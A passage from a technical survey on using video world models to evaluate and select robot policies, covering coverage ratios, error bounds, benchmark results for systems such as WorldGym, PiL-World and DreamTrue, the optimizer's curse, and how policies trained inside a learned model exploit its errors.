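Computing this gap directly would require running each policy in the real environment. Dann and colleagues therefore use a critic, a function that measures the model's one-step errors, and prove that the critic's loss bounds the gap up to a factor that depends on coverage. Finding the worst policy becomes a reinforcement learning problem whose reward is the critic's one-step error. The resulting policy visits the states where the model needs correcting, and the method collects new data there. In continuous-control experiments, the method reduced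 prediction error in strategically important regions by a factor of 1.5 to 2.2.

A laboratory with only a log cannot collect that extra data. For practical use, Dann and colleagues recommend a method closer to ordinary training, a one-step loss averaged over the states that relevant policies visit. Likelihood can serve as this loss.

Prediction losses also provide more training targets per recording. A recording of 220 frames gives a target for every pixel in every frame but only one success label. Training on pixels also does not require choosing policies or value functions in advance, which suits an evaluator meant for policies that do not exist yet.

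### Picture quality as evidence about policies

Developers often judge video models by pixel error, by perceptual similarity, which compares images using a neural network's features, or by human ratings. Yu and colleagues argue that the evidence for a model has to match the claim made about it, and they sort tests into eight levels. The lower four assess the video, checking whether it looks real, matches a recording, fits the instruction and obeys physics. The upper four concern decisions, checking whether the model shows the correct effect of a different action, predicts success, ranks policies correctly and leads to better policies when used.

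On this view, a model offered as a policy evaluator needs evidence from the upper levels, and attractive video should not make up for failure there. Yu and colleagues also want developers to publish a "decision contract" that states the tasks, policies, actions, horizon and use for which they vouch. This applies the lesson of value equivalence that a model's accuracy has a clear meaning only for a stated set of policies and outcomes. Yu and colleagues found that, of roughly forty works on training, testing or supplying data for robot policies, only about a dozen measured whether the model ranked fixed policies correctly.

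Yu and colleagues suggest, as an illustration, that an evaluator for tabletop tasks should put at least 75 per cent of policy pairs in the right order. For real robots, they set a minimum of three to five policies of clearly different strength. A model that ordered the policies at random would pass the threshold 17 per cent of the time with three policies and 12 per cent with five, so the confidence intervals they also request matter more than the threshold.

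Two benchmarks test whether video quality predicts how useful a video model is for robotics. WorldArena gives models 16 scores for video quality and also measures how well they generate training data, evaluate policies and plan. The models ranked differently on video quality than on these tasks. RoboWM-Bench converts generated videos into robot actions and runs them in a simulator. Video quality did not reliably predict whether the actions completed the task, although some failures may come from the conversion step rather than the video.

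### GigaWorld-1's video grades and success rates

*GigaWorld-1* at first seems to show the opposite. Its benchmark, WMBench, contains 2,989 recorded attempts at eight tasks, about half by human operators and half by robot policies. The company GigaAI and its co-authors collected 324,000 short generated segments from entries to a competition with more than 100 teams. Each complete closed-loop attempt chains together 20 to 30 of these segments. Three people graded every attempt from 0 to 3. Matching the real attempt's success or failure is effectively worth two points, and video without distorted objects or impossible physics is worth one.

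Measures of visual fidelity had an average correlation of 0.78 with these grades across the entries, the highest of any group of measures. But the grade includes a point for clean video, so a model that always produces clean video and gets the outcome right 40 per cent of the time averages 1.8, while a model with flawed video that gets the outcome right 60 per cent of the time averages 1.2. The correlation is therefore weak evidence about whether better-looking video makes a better evaluator.

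The grades showed that some measures were misleading. Background consistency and photometric consistency, which tracks the stability of textures, had correlations of −0.45 and −0.42 with the grades, respectively. A frozen video in which the robot never moves can score well on both. Even so, photometric consistency influenced the paper's advice on training data. *GigaWorld-1* recommends adding general videos of physical events to robot recordings because this raised an average of seven measures. That increase came entirely from photometric consistency, which rose from 0.32 to 0.63. The average of the other six fell slightly, from 0.619 to 0.612, according to the paper's individual scores.

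The paper's headline gain of 14.9 per cent also comes from grading videos. It is the gain of GigaAI's larger model over Wan 2.2, the strongest general-purpose model in the study, on an average of six video measures. The gain over Cosmos-Predict2.5, the strongest baseline overall, is 11.6 per cent. GigaAI's model scores lower than Cosmos on image quality (0.68 against 0.72) but twice as high on matching the arm's recorded path (0.36 against 0.18). The path score matters for evaluation because the arm in the video has to go where the policy sends it.

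The way a model receives actions had a large effect on that score. In a smaller Wan model, feeding in actions through cross-attention raised the score only from 0.158, without any action input, to 0.162. Drawing the actions as maps aligned with the image and attaching these to the model's input raised it to 0.353.

A separate test ran policies in closed loop on four tasks, including putting a banana in a basket and folding paper boxes, and compared success rates in the generated videos with real ones. The competition models often overestimated success, and GigaAI's model came closer to the real rates. This is direct evidence about evaluation, but because the comparison is across tasks and their subtasks, it shows that the model reproduces which steps are difficult, not whether it can be used to identify the better of two policies.

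### Latents that follow the robot's actions

*Video World Models Need Predictable Latents* allows a more direct comparison, because it changes one part of the autoencoder's training at a time and measures both video error and agreement with real policy results. Ordinary reconstruction training gives most of the weight to the background, as in the mug example. One change gives the decoder an earlier frame from which it can recover the background, so the latent only has to describe what differs from that frame.

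The other change adds a temporal objective. Latent prediction trains the autoencoder so that a small network can predict the next latent from the current latent and the action. Inverse dynamics trains the autoencoder so that a network can recover the action from two consecutive latents.

Predictability alone would be a poor goal because a latent that never changes is perfectly predictable, an objection Jiang also raises to methods that choose a compact state by how well it predicts itself. The paper therefore keeps the reconstruction loss as well. It first tests both losses together on artificial observations made of two numbers that follow the actions and 100 numbers of pure noise. Compared with reconstruction alone, the combination cut the error in predicting the next latent almost fiftyfold and reconstructed the observation nearly as well.

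The policy test ran three robot policies in five versions of the video model on WorldGym's tasks, and Claude Opus 5.5 judged whether they succeeded. The table shows pixel errors, multiplied by 1,000, and the correlation between generated and real success rates. The model generated frames with either ten or two denoising passes, and using two takes much less compute.

| Autoencoder training | Pixel error, familiar setup | Pixel error, new setups | Correlation, ten passes | Correlation, two passes |
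|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original, no further training | 14.8 | 34.8 | 0.57 | 0.21 |
| Reconstruction | 14.3 | 36.2 | 0.51 | 0.21 |
| Reconstruction, earlier frame | 14.0 | 31.5 | 0.49 | 0.15 |
| Inverse dynamics, earlier frame | 13.1 | 27.9 | 0.57 | 0.51 |
| Latent prediction, earlier frame | 14.3 | 27.5 | 0.62 | 0.67 |

Giving the decoder an earlier frame lowered both pixel errors but did not improve the correlation with real results. Latent prediction had almost the same error on the familiar setup as plain reconstruction, yet it had the highest correlation. Across the five models, error on the familiar setup has a correlation of only 0.02 with agreement at ten passes. Error on new setups has a stronger correlation of −0.57, meaning that lower error goes with better agreement. Five models are too few to settle how useful either measure is.

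The differences at ten passes are also uncertain. Each policy correlation comes from one training run and has a standard error of 0.07 to 0.10, so the gap between 0.62 and 0.51 could be due to chance. At two passes, the gap between 0.67 and 0.21 is several times its standard error. But the correlation is calculated across tasks as well as policies, so some of this improvement may reflect task difficulty.

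Neither temporal objective uses rewards, values or a target policy, so a laboratory needs only recordings with actions. They favour whatever changes predictably as the robot moves, including the gripper and the mug but also the arm's shadow, which rarely affects whether a task succeeds.

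## Policies that leave the training data

The simulation lemma averages a model's errors over the states that the target policy visits. A laboratory can measure those errors only on recordings, which contain the states that the behaviour policy visited. Luo and colleagues give a version of the lemma that separates the model's error on the data from the mismatch between the two policies:

$$|V^\pi-\hat V^\pi|\le\frac{\sqrt2\,\gamma R_{\max}}{(1-\gamma)^2}\sqrt{\varepsilon_m}+\frac{2\sqrt2\,R_{\max}}{(1-\gamma)^2}\sqrt{\varepsilon_\pi}$$

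Here $\varepsilon_m$ bounds the average Kullback–Leibler divergence between the real dynamics and the model on the logged data. $\varepsilon_\pi$ bounds the same divergence between the action probabilities of the target and behaviour policies, in the state where it is largest.

One way to derive the bound is to go from the target policy's value in the model to its value in reality in three steps. The first step replaces the target policy with the behaviour policy inside the model, the second replaces the model with reality, and the third puts the target policy back. The middle step contributes the first term of the bound, because the log contains exactly the states that the behaviour policy visits. The other two steps each contribute half of the second term.

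The bound is very loose. With γ = 0.99 and rewards between 0 and 1, no value can exceed 100, but the second term alone exceeds 100 unless $\varepsilon_\pi$ is below about 0.0000125. A deterministic target policy meets that condition only if the behaviour policy would choose the same action about 99.999 per cent of the time in every state. Even a perfect model would not reduce the second term.

### The coverage ratio

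A tighter bound looks at where the target policy goes. Let $d^\pi(s,a)$ be the share of its steps that the target policy spends taking action $a$ in state $s$ in the real environment, and let $d^{\mathcal D}(s,a)$ be the share of the log with that state and action. The coverage ratio is

$$w(s,a)=\frac{d^\pi(s,a)}{d^{\mathcal D}(s,a)}$$

This is the same density ratio that the DICE methods estimate. If the log contains every pair that the target policy visits, weighting the logged errors by this ratio gives the average error that the policy meets:

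$$\mathbb E_{d^\pi}[\varepsilon(s,a)]=\mathbb E_{\mathcal D}[w(s,a)\,\varepsilon(s,a)]\le C\,\mathbb E_{\mathcal D}[\varepsilon(s,a)]$$

where $C$ is the largest coverage ratio and $\varepsilon(s,a)$ is the model's total variation error for that pair.

Suppose a robot lifts mugs, and 1 per cent of the steps in the log come just after a missed grasp. In half of those cases the model shows the mug rising anyway, so its error there is 0.5, and it makes no errors elsewhere. Its average error on held-out recordings from the same source is 0.01 × 0.5 = 0.005. The target policy misses more grasps than the operators did, and 30 per cent of its steps come just after a miss. The model's average error on those recordings would therefore understate its average error on the target policy's steps, which is 0.3 × 0.5 = 0.15, by a factor of 30. The coverage ratio is 0.30/0.01 = 30 after a missed grasp and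 about 0.7 elsewhere.

For a task that lasts five steps, each a chunk of video, the simulation lemma allows an error of up to 0.75 in the success probability. Using the held-out error instead would give a bound of 0.025.

More data from the same operators would help only slowly. If the error after a missed grasp is inversely proportional to the square root of the number of examples, reducing it from 0.5 to 0.05 takes a hundred times as many examples. A log of 10,000 steps contains 100 examples, so the operators would have to record a million steps to collect the 10,000 needed. If the laboratory staged missed grasps instead, it would need only 9,900 more steps.

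If the log has no missed grasps, the coverage ratio is infinite and the held-out error is zero. A laboratory can't calculate the ratio exactly without running the policy, but disagreement within an ensemble can flag some unfamiliar states.

### Remedies developed for smaller models

In 2018, Yao Liu and colleagues proposed representation balancing, an idea they borrowed from methods that estimate how a treatment would have affected patients who did not receive it. If doctors give a drug mostly to very sick patients, a model of its effects learns little about healthier ones. Off-policy evaluation has a similar problem, because the log contains the results of the target policy's action only where the behaviour policy took that action.

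Their network turns each state into an internal representation and predicts the next state and reward from it. Leaving out weights and regularisation, the training loss is

$$\text{prediction error}+\alpha\,\mathrm{dist}\big(\Phi_{\text{same}},\Phi_{\text{other}}\big)$$

$\Phi_{\text{same}}$ is the distribution of representations in states where the logged action agrees with the target policy, and $\Phi_{\text{other}}$ is the distribution where it does not. The constant α weights the second term, which penalizes features that differ between the two groups, so the network tends to use them only if they improve prediction enough. Liu and colleagues derived this loss from a bound on the error of the value estimate. They reported substantially lower mean squared error on standard control problems and in a simulator of HIV treatment.

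Balancing works best when the groups differ in something that does not affect the outcome, such as the lighting on the day of recording. It can do harm when the difference affects the outcome. For example, if all the off-centre grasps are in one group, leaving the gripper's offset out of the representation makes the groups look alike, but the model then can't predict which grasps will slip.

Omer Gottesman and colleagues (2019) combined two models. A nonparametric model copies the outcome of the most similar logged transition, as in the artificial trajectories of Fonteneau and colleagues. It is accurate close to the data, even where the dynamics are complicated. A parametric model, such as a fitted equation, can extrapolate further if its form is roughly right. The method estimates each model's error around the current state, then uses a planner to choose which model makes each prediction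 in the rollout. The planner minimises the estimated error in the total reward, so it may choose a slightly worse prediction now to avoid a region where both models are poor. Across several domains, the combination was more accurate than either model alone or importance-sampling estimators.

Applying this to video would require a good estimate of local error for images, which raises the same problem of measuring distance between frames. Some systems do use a fixed division of work between different kinds of model. In driving, OmniDreams generates the sensor images while a conventional simulator handles traffic and physics, according to *Reading, Writing, Sharing, and Interacting with the World through Video*.

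Policy-conditioned models receive a description of the target policy as an extra input. A network of limited size has to compromise on accuracy across the situations in its data, and the extra input lets it adjust its predictions to the situations the target policy tends to reach. The network needs training data from several policies to learn how this adjustment should depend on the policy. Ruifeng Chen and colleagues (2024) reported that such a model clearly outperformed earlier methods on the benchmark of Fu and colleagues, and that it helped most when the data came from diverse policies. Yu and colleagues include this work among the studies that directly test a model on value estimation and policy selection.

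These methods make better use of the log, but they can't recover the outcome of an event that neither the log nor the model's assumptions describe.

### OpenVLA with and without noise

The first version of WorldGym tested how a video model performs when policies leave its training data. Quevedo and colleagues treated OpenVLA as an in-distribution policy because it had collected some of that data. WorldGym underestimated OpenVLA's success rate on all four LIBERO suites. On Spatial, the actual rate was 0.91 and WorldGym estimated 0.69; on Long, the actual rate was 0.47 and the estimate was 0.16.

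They then added random Gaussian noise to OpenVLA's actions, which produced movements unlike those in the training data. The table gives the results over all LIBERO tasks. Its first row, without noise, is the plain average of the four suites.

| Noise added to OpenVLA's actions | Success rate in the simulator | WorldGym's estimate |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.67 | 0.42 |
| 0.1 | 0.09 | 0.50 |
| 0.2 | 0.06 | 0.28 |
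| 0.5 | 0.00 | 0.12 |

WorldGym overestimated every noisy policy. Errors by the judge, GPT-4o, on simulator videos can't explain this, because it had no false positives on the Object suite. Even at the false-positive rate of 0.03 it had on RT-1 recordings, it would score a policy that succeeds 9 per cent of the time at only about 0.10. Quevedo and colleagues conclude that the world model is more likely to generate a false success when the actions are unfamiliar.

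They also point out that the estimates put the three noisy policies in the right order. That is weak evidence, since the estimates have standard errors of about 0.15 and the simulator's success rates of 0.09 and 0.06 are too close to tell apart. The order is also wrong once the original policy is included. OpenVLA without noise succeeds about seven times as often as the version with the least noise, yet its average estimate is lower, at 0.42 compared with 0.50. A laboratory that chose the policy with the highest of the four estimates would deploy one that fails 91 per cent of the time. The difference between the two estimates could be due to chance, but a useful evaluator should have separated these policies easily.

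With noise of 0.1, WorldGym turned at least 45 per cent of failures into successes: (0.50 − 0.09)/0.91. The share was at least 23 per cent at 0.2 and 12 per cent at 0.5. These figures are as uncertain as the estimates behind them, but they suggest that WorldGym is more likely to show a success after a near miss than after a wild movement. Near misses are also the failures a laboratory will see most often when it evaluates a moderately good policy.

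### What the published version of WorldGym retains

The 2026 version by Quevedo and colleagues retains the warning that realistic interaction with objects is difficult. Its abstract no longer mentions the underestimates and overestimates, and Quevedo and colleagues' project page lists no test with noisy actions. The main comparison is now with real robots on 17 tasks from the Bridge setup. An online summary of the paper by Quevedo and colleagues gives these overall success rates:

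| Policy | Real robot | WorldGym |
|---|---|---|
| OpenVLA | 70.6% | 67.4% |
| Octo | 20.0% | 23.8% |
| RT-1-X | 18.5% | 15.5% |

These estimates are far closer than the earlier ones. Octo and RT-1-X fail about four times out of five, and WorldGym shows most of those failures, so a policy's low success rate does not by itself cause the model to overestimate success.

However, the two tests used different policies and rollout lengths. The three policies in the later test all learned from Bridge recordings, which are also in the world model's training data, so their mistakes may stay closer to recorded movements than random noise does. The rollouts are also shorter. *Video World Models Need Predictable Latents*, which repeats the Bridge test, runs each policy for 40 frames, compared with hundreds of steps on LIBERO. The later result therefore can't settle whether WorldGym still shows an unfamiliar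 policy's near misses as successes. Repeating the noise test with the newer model would settle that question.

The published version uses "out of distribution" mainly for unfamiliar scenes and instructions. Quevedo and colleagues edit the first image, for example to add distracting objects, and test whether the policy still succeeds. According to the same summary, distractors reduced OpenVLA's success rate in the video model from 67.4 to 39.4 per cent and Octo's from 23.8 to 4.1 per cent. The edited image may be as unfamiliar to the video model as to the policy, so only real trials in the edited scenes can show how much of each drop is due to the policy.

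### Why a missed grasp can still lift the mug

Robot data sets consist mostly of successful demonstrations. Suppose a log has 1,000 attempts to grasp a mug, and 10 miss because the gripper closes a centimetre off-centre, which looks almost the same in the image as closing in the right place. A model that shows the mug rising after every attempt is wrong about only 10 recordings. To get those right, it would have to learn the effect of a small offset from 10 examples, and doing so would hardly reduce its training loss. If a target policy then misses 300 grasps in 1,000, this model shows all of them holding.

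The operators' habits make the problem worse. An operator who misses a grasp usually tries again instead of lifting the arm, so the recorded actions indicate whether the grasp worked, as replay tests showed. The model learns this correlation between lifting and success. When a policy doesn't detect its own miss and still commands the arm to rise, the model generates video of the mug in the gripper. GALILEO, which Yu and colleagues list as a method for counterfactual prediction, addresses this kind of bias, which comes from how the behaviour policy (here, the operators) chose actions.

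Both explanations fit the noise test on LIBERO. Under slight noise, the arm still approaches the object, closes its gripper and rises, much as in a successful demonstration, while heavy noise destroys that pattern.

The obvious remedy is to train on attempts in which the gripper closes and rises without the object. PiL-World uses real failures, while DreamTrue trains on altered actions that have no recorded outcome.

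### PiL-World and recorded failures

In *PiL-World*, Ma, Su and colleagues (2026) evaluated the vision-language-action policy π₀ on three tasks for a two-armed robot: sorting cubes by size, stacking bowls and stacking blocks. They trained the policy only on successful demonstrations. The video model's training on the same tasks also included failed attempts by human operators.

PiL-World starts from the 14-billion-parameter version of Wan2.1. Ma and colleagues first trained it on RealSource World, a data set of 11,428 two-armed robot recordings covering 35 tasks, and then on their own recordings of the three tasks. The model receives each planned movement as markers drawn on the main camera's image, which show where the grippers will be and how far open they will be. It also receives five recent frames from each camera. The policy outputs 50 actions at a time, and the model generates 15 frames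 that cover the first 45 of them. The last frame then goes back to the policy, and this cycle runs for at most five rounds.

Each test began at the start of a subtask, such as placing one bowl on another. The real robot and the video model started from the same observation, and three people judged both results. The table compares PiL-World with Ctrl-World.

| Task | Subtasks | Real success rate | PiL-World | Ctrl-World |
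|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sorting cubes | 60 | 83.3% | 68.3% | 11.5% |
| Stacking bowls | 54 | 96.7% | 92.5% | 24.1% |
| Stacking blocks | 40 | 50.0% | 33.3% | 4.9% |

PiL-World's average error was 12.0 percentage points, compared with 63.2 for Ctrl-World. Ma and colleagues also measured how much of each rollout passed before the first obvious impossibility, such as an object vanishing or moving without contact. The average was 70 per cent for PiL-World and 42 per cent for Ctrl-World. PiL-World's figure fell to 43 per cent when stacking blocks, where a small error in position can topple the tower.

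PiL-World's estimates correlated with the real success rates at 0.94 across three tasks and several checkpoints of the policy. The tasks differ greatly in difficulty, so part of that correlation may reflect differences between tasks rather than between checkpoints.

The experiment does not show how much the failed attempts contributed. PiL-World also differs from Ctrl-World in its pretraining, action input and memory, and Ma and colleagues did not train a version without the failed attempts. Removing the memory, the only component they removed, roughly tripled the error in a single prediction, from 0.097 to 0.315 on the cube-sorting task, so components other than the failure data matter.

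Both models underestimated success on all three tasks, so the baseline, Ctrl-World, did not show the overestimation that failure data are supposed to correct. Its rollouts may have broken down before the robot could finish, which would hide any tendency to turn failed attempts into successes. Ctrl-World did overestimate success in tests by Bardhan and colleagues, so a correction factor learned in one laboratory may shift estimates in the wrong direction in another.

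Failure data could also make a model overestimate how often a policy fails. When the camera images don't show whether the gripper has a firm hold, the model's prediction depends on how often similar grasps failed in training. If half of those grasps failed but the target policy fails on only a fifth of such grasps, the model will show too many failures. A laboratory that stages failures therefore has to consider their proportion as well as their number.

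### DreamTrue and actions that nobody recorded

Collecting failures on a real robot takes time, and each failure shows only one way to go wrong. *DreamTrue* (Li, Li et al., 2026) instead alters the actions recorded in a demonstration. It shifts or rotates the gripper's final pose, generates a new path to that pose from the original starting pose, and computes the joint movements needed to follow it. The result is a counterfactual action sequence, one that the robot could have carried out in that scene but did not.

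No video exists of what would have happened, so ordinary training is impossible. But some errors are visible without a reference. If the gripper closes on air and the object rises with it, the video is wrong whatever the true outcome was. Li and colleagues collected human labels for three kinds of defect: in the robot, in the objects and in how they interact. They trained a vision-language model on 31,600 videos to predict these labels, then used it as follows:

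1. Choose a scene with either its recorded actions or a counterfactual sequence.
2. Generate a group of videos from the same scene and actions.
3. Score each video by the predicted probability of each defect. For recorded actions, add a score for similarity to the real video.
4. Adjust the generator towards the videos with better scores and away from the others, with a loss of the same form as PersistWorld's.

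Before this stage, the generator had trained on 2,232 hours of recordings from four data sets, three of real robots and one simulated. Li and colleagues had also corrected the camera positions stored with the real recordings. On AgiBot, a collection of two-armed robot recordings, this reduced the average error in the generated gripper's position from 7.7 to 4.6 pixels. In an image 320 pixels wide, an error of a few pixels can change whether the gripper appears to touch an object.

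For the test, Li and colleagues made 160 counterfactual sequences from 54 AgiBot tasks. Three people marked defects in the videos without knowing which model had made each one.

| Model | Similarity to real video on recorded actions (dB) | Interaction defects on counterfactual actions |
|---|---|---|
| DreamTrue before the last stage | 22.7 | 48% |
| DreamTrue | 23.1 | 6% |
| GE-Sim 2.0 | 19.9 | 8% |
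| DreamDojo | 19.3 | 16% |
| Genie Envisioner | 20.7 | 54% |
| EnerVerse-AC | 19.2 | 48% |

The first two rows are the best evidence here that training on unfamiliar actions helps, because they compare the same model before and after that training. The number of videos with defects dropped from 77 to 10. Before the last stage, the model reproduced recorded actions better than any competitor did, so it would have ranked first among those models in a replay test on demonstrations, yet objects behaved impossibly in almost half of its counterfactual videos. DreamTrue leads GE-Sim 2.0 by only two videos, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

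A video without defects can still show the wrong outcome. When a gripper closes near the edge of a mug, a hold and a slip may both look plausible, and the scoring model has no information about which would happen or how often. It may even give a higher score to a defect-free video of a miss when the real robot would have succeeded. Its judgements of interaction defects also match the human label on only 83 per cent of held-out videos.

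Li and colleagues therefore tested whether the generated videos showed the right outcomes. Four vision-language-action policies each made 60 attempts across three simulated tasks, and 96 of the 240 attempts succeeded. DreamTrue and Ctrl-World each generated a video of every attempt from its first observation and its actions, and people judged the results.

| | Ctrl-World | DreamTrue |
|---|---|---|
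| Failures shown as successes (of 144) | 26 | 12 |
| Successes shown as failures (of 96) | 13 | 11 |
| Average error in success rate, percentage points | 12.9 | 7.1 |
| Average bias, percentage points | +5.4 | +0.4 |

The error is averaged over 24 combinations of task, policy and visual setting, with ten attempts in each. DreamTrue's bias is close to zero because its two kinds of mistake almost cancel, but it also makes fewer mistakes overall.

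This test replayed actions that the policies had already chosen in the simulator, so errors in the video could not change what a policy did next. It checks only whether the model shows the right result of a failed movement. The comparison also leaves out the version of DreamTrue before its last training stage, so it can't show how much of the improvement over Ctrl-World came from counterfactual training. DreamTrue's ordinary training data included recordings from the simulator's own collection, RoboTwin 2.0, and these may account for some of the improvement.

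A laboratory can also collect new trials with the policies it is developing, as VLAW does while alternately improving the policy and the world model.

### One physical world, many data sets

Quevedo and colleagues argue for model-based evaluation on the grounds that all tasks share one physical world. The same argument supports a more optimistic view of coverage. Even if a video model's training data doesn't show this policy dropping this mug, it may show many other objects falling.

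In the mug example, the laboratory has 10 missed grasps among 1,000. Suppose it adds 99,000 grasps from other tasks, 1 per cent of which also miss. Missed grasps are still 1 per cent of the data, so their coverage ratio is still 30, but the model now has 1,000 examples of them instead of 10. If the new examples are as useful as the original ones, and the error is inversely proportional to the square root of the number of examples, the error after a missed grasp falls from 0.5 to 0.05 and the target policy's average error falls from 0.15 to 0.015.

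The argument depends on what carries over between recordings. Gravity is the same in every kitchen, but friction, weight and gripper shape vary, and a camera may not reveal them. The network must also recognise that a bottle slipping from one gripper and a mug slipping from another are the same kind of event. The extra recordings also have to contain failures. DreamTrue's four data sets were broad, but after its first training stage, 48 per cent of the counterfactual videos still contained impossible interactions. Adding successful demonstrations from more places may leave the same gap.

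DreamDojo, which learned partly from a large collection of human videos, had a more encouraging defect rate of 16 per cent, but its robot arm followed the counterfactual actions less accurately than DreamTrue's. It scored 0.64, against 0.87 before DreamTrue's last stage. An arm that does not follow the policy's actions may avoid the difficult contact altogether, and so produce fewer defects.

*World-in-World* (Zhang and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark that uses world models in closed loop, found that more training on recorded actions and observations improved task success more than a better pretrained video generator did. This suggests that general video is a poor substitute for recordings of what actions do, though the benchmark doesn't measure the accuracy of policy estimates. *GigaWorld-1* also lists pretraining and data composition among the factors that affect how reliable an evaluator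 is.

WorldGym's close estimates on the 17 Bridge tasks partly support the argument. According to the online summary, those tasks were not in the Bridge training set, so the model generalized to new tasks to some extent. But the policies were also trained on Bridge data, and the argument is supposed to hold for any policy.

A direct test would be to train the same video model on four datasets of equal size. The first would contain only successful recordings of a target task. The other three would replace some of those recordings with successes from other tasks, failures from other tasks, or failures from the target task, respectively. Researchers would then run policies that produced none of the recordings, including noisy policies, and count how many real failures each model shows as successes. If physical knowledge carries over between tasks, failures from other tasks should reduce that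 number even when the training data contains no failures of the target task. Distinguishing a false-success rate of 18 per cent from one of 8 per cent, roughly the rates of Ctrl-World and DreamTrue, would take about 170 failed attempts per model.

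## Choosing policies with the model that scores them

A laboratory can use a model to score one fixed policy, to pick the best of many policies, or to train a policy inside the model. The same model errors do more damage in each successive use. A fixed policy encounters the model's errors only by chance, whereas selection and training both favour policies that the model scores too highly.

### The optimizer's curse

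Suppose 20 policies each succeed half the time, and the model's estimates of their success rates are right on average but have independent, normally distributed errors with a standard deviation of 0.08. If the laboratory picks a policy before seeing the estimates, that policy's expected estimate is 0.50. The highest of the 20 estimates averages about 0.65, because the largest of 20 draws from a standard normal distribution averages 1.87, and 1.87 × 0.08 is about 0.15.

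Smith and Winkler (2006), in *The Optimizer's Curse*, described this effect in decision analysis, where an analyst estimates the value of several options and recommends the one with the highest estimate. If the options are equally good, the analyst overrates the winner by 0.85 standard deviations with three options, 1.03 with four and 1.54 with ten. Ben-Haim (2019), in *Lecture Notes on the Optimizer's Curse*, reproduces these examples and gives a short proof that requires neither equal options nor normal errors. Let $i^*$ be the policy with the highest estimate and $i'$ the policy with the highest true value. Then

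$$\hat V_{i^*}-V_{i^*}\ \ge\ \hat V_{i^*}-V_{i'}\ \ge\ \hat V_{i'}-V_{i'}$$

The first inequality holds because no policy has a higher true value than $i'$, and the second because no policy has a higher estimate than $i^*$. The right-hand side is zero on average, since the estimates are unbiased and $i'$ does not depend on them. The winner's error on the left is therefore zero or more on average.

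When all the policies are equally good, any choice is as good as another, but the winner's score is misleading, which matters if a policy has to clear a minimum before deployment. When the policies differ, the laboratory overrates the winner by less, but it can also pick the wrong one. Smith and Winkler's 2007 correction gives figures for three options with evenly spaced values. If three policies have success rates of 0.42, 0.50 and 0.58, and the errors again have a standard deviation of 0.08, the laboratory picks the best one 73 per cent of the time and overrates its choice by about 0.04 on average. The original article put the overestimate at less than half of that. If the gaps are twice as wide, the laboratory picks the best policy 92 per cent of the time and overrates its choice by less than 0.02 on average.

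Smith and Winkler recommend combining each estimate with what the analyst believed beforehand. If the true values of similar policies have mean $m$ and standard deviation τ, and the estimates have error σ, the combined estimate for normal distributions is

$$m+\frac{\tau^2}{\tau^2+\sigma^2}\,(\hat V_i-m)$$

With $m$ = 0.50 and τ = σ = 0.08, an estimate of 0.65 becomes 0.575. Ben-Haim objects that the analyst has to get these distributions from somewhere. A laboratory that has run real trials of earlier policies can estimate them if the new policies resemble the old ones.

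### Errors that all policies share

The calculation for 20 policies assumed independent errors. In practice, estimates from one model have some error in common:

$$\hat V_i=V_i+b+e_i$$

Here $b$ is the same for every policy and $e_i$ is specific to policy $i$. Subtracting one estimate from another cancels $b$, so only the policy-specific errors can change the ranking. Smith and Winkler's example of a shared error comes from a set of plans for one oil field that all rely on the same estimate of how much oil it contains. If three quarters of the variance in the earlier example came from a shared error, the specific errors would have a standard deviation of 0.04, and the average overestimate for the highest-scoring of 20 policies would halve to about 0.075.

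Evaluating the winner again in the same model removes only part of the overestimate. Suppose each of the 20 estimates came from 100 rollouts. Sampling error then has a standard deviation of 0.05, and the model's policy-specific error must have one of about 0.062 to produce the total of 0.08. Of the winner's average excess of 0.15, about 0.06 comes from lucky rollouts and 0.09 from the model's error. Fresh rollouts would lower the estimate from 0.65 to about 0.59, still well above the true rate of 0.50.

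Video models can make large errors that differ from policy to policy. WorldGym scored OpenVLA too low and the noisy versions of the same policy too high, so applying the same correction to every score would not have fixed the ranking.

### How training finds a model's faults

Training inside a model raises the estimated value, which is the sum of the true value and the model's error:

$$\hat V^\pi=V^\pi+(\hat V^\pi-V^\pi)$$

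An update can raise this sum by improving the policy or by increasing the error, and we can't tell which from the model alone.

Suppose a robot can lift a mug by grasping its body, which works 70 per cent of the time both in reality and in the model. It can also push up against the handle, which works 10 per cent of the time in reality but 95 per cent in the model. A policy that pushes in 2 per cent of attempts has a true success rate of 0.688, and the model estimates 0.705. A test of this policy would hardly reveal an overestimate of 0.017. But training inside the model rewards pushing, and if the policy ends up pushing every time, the model, though unchanged, estimates a success rate of 0.95 when the true rate is 0.10.

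The speed of this drift depends on the training method. Group relative policy optimization (GRPO) runs the policy several times from the same starting image and compares each rollout's reward $R_i$ with the others in the group:

$$\hat A_i=\frac{R_i-\mathrm{mean}(R)}{\mathrm{std}(R)}$$

It makes the actions in above-average rollouts more likely and those in below-average rollouts less likely. In the mug example, pushing therefore tends to become more likely with each update, and a training run can contain many updates. A gentler method generates a batch of rollouts, keeps the successful ones and trains the policy to imitate them. One round would raise the share of pushes from 2 to 2.7 per cent and a second to 3.6 per cent, so a laboratory that stopped after two rounds would barely notice the fault.

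### Model exploitation before video world models

In 1997, Christopher Atkeson and Juan Carlos Santamaria compared learning with and without a fitted model on a pendulum task and found that learning with the model needed less data. Deisenroth and Rasmussen, who developed PILCO, later called model bias one of the key problems of such methods. They meant that a controller treats the fitted model as if it were exact, which does the most harm when data are scarce. PILCO therefore accounted for the model's uncertainty when planning.

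David Ha and Jürgen Schmidhuber gave the best-known example of exploitation in 2018. They trained a neural network to imitate a video game in which the player dodges fireballs shot by monsters, then trained a controller inside the imitation. Some controllers found ways of moving that stopped the monsters from firing or made fireballs vanish as they formed. In a nearly deterministic version of the imitation, the controller survived almost the full 2,100 steps, but in the real game it lasted fewer than 200, about as long as a player that moved at random. Adding randomness to the imitation made its faults harder to exploit, and a controller trained with a moderate amount survived about 1,100 steps in the real game.

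Thanard Kurutach and colleagues studied the same problem in simulated control tasks that year. Policies trained in a single neural-network model could do well in that model but much worse in the actual environment, because training moved them to states with little data. Training in several models at once reduced the gap.

In these experiments, researchers could run the trained policy in the original game or simulator as often as they liked, so they could easily measure the gap between imagined and real returns.

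### Short rollouts and complete tasks

Michael Janner and colleagues (2019) limited the effect of model errors by keeping rollouts short. Their method starts each rollout from a state recorded in the real environment, runs the policy in the model for a few steps, and estimates later rewards with a learned value function. Luo and colleagues attribute this choice to compounding error. Short rollouts also make exploitation harder. If a policy needs 30 generated steps to reach a fault in the model, it can't learn to exploit that fault from five-step rollouts that start from recorded states.

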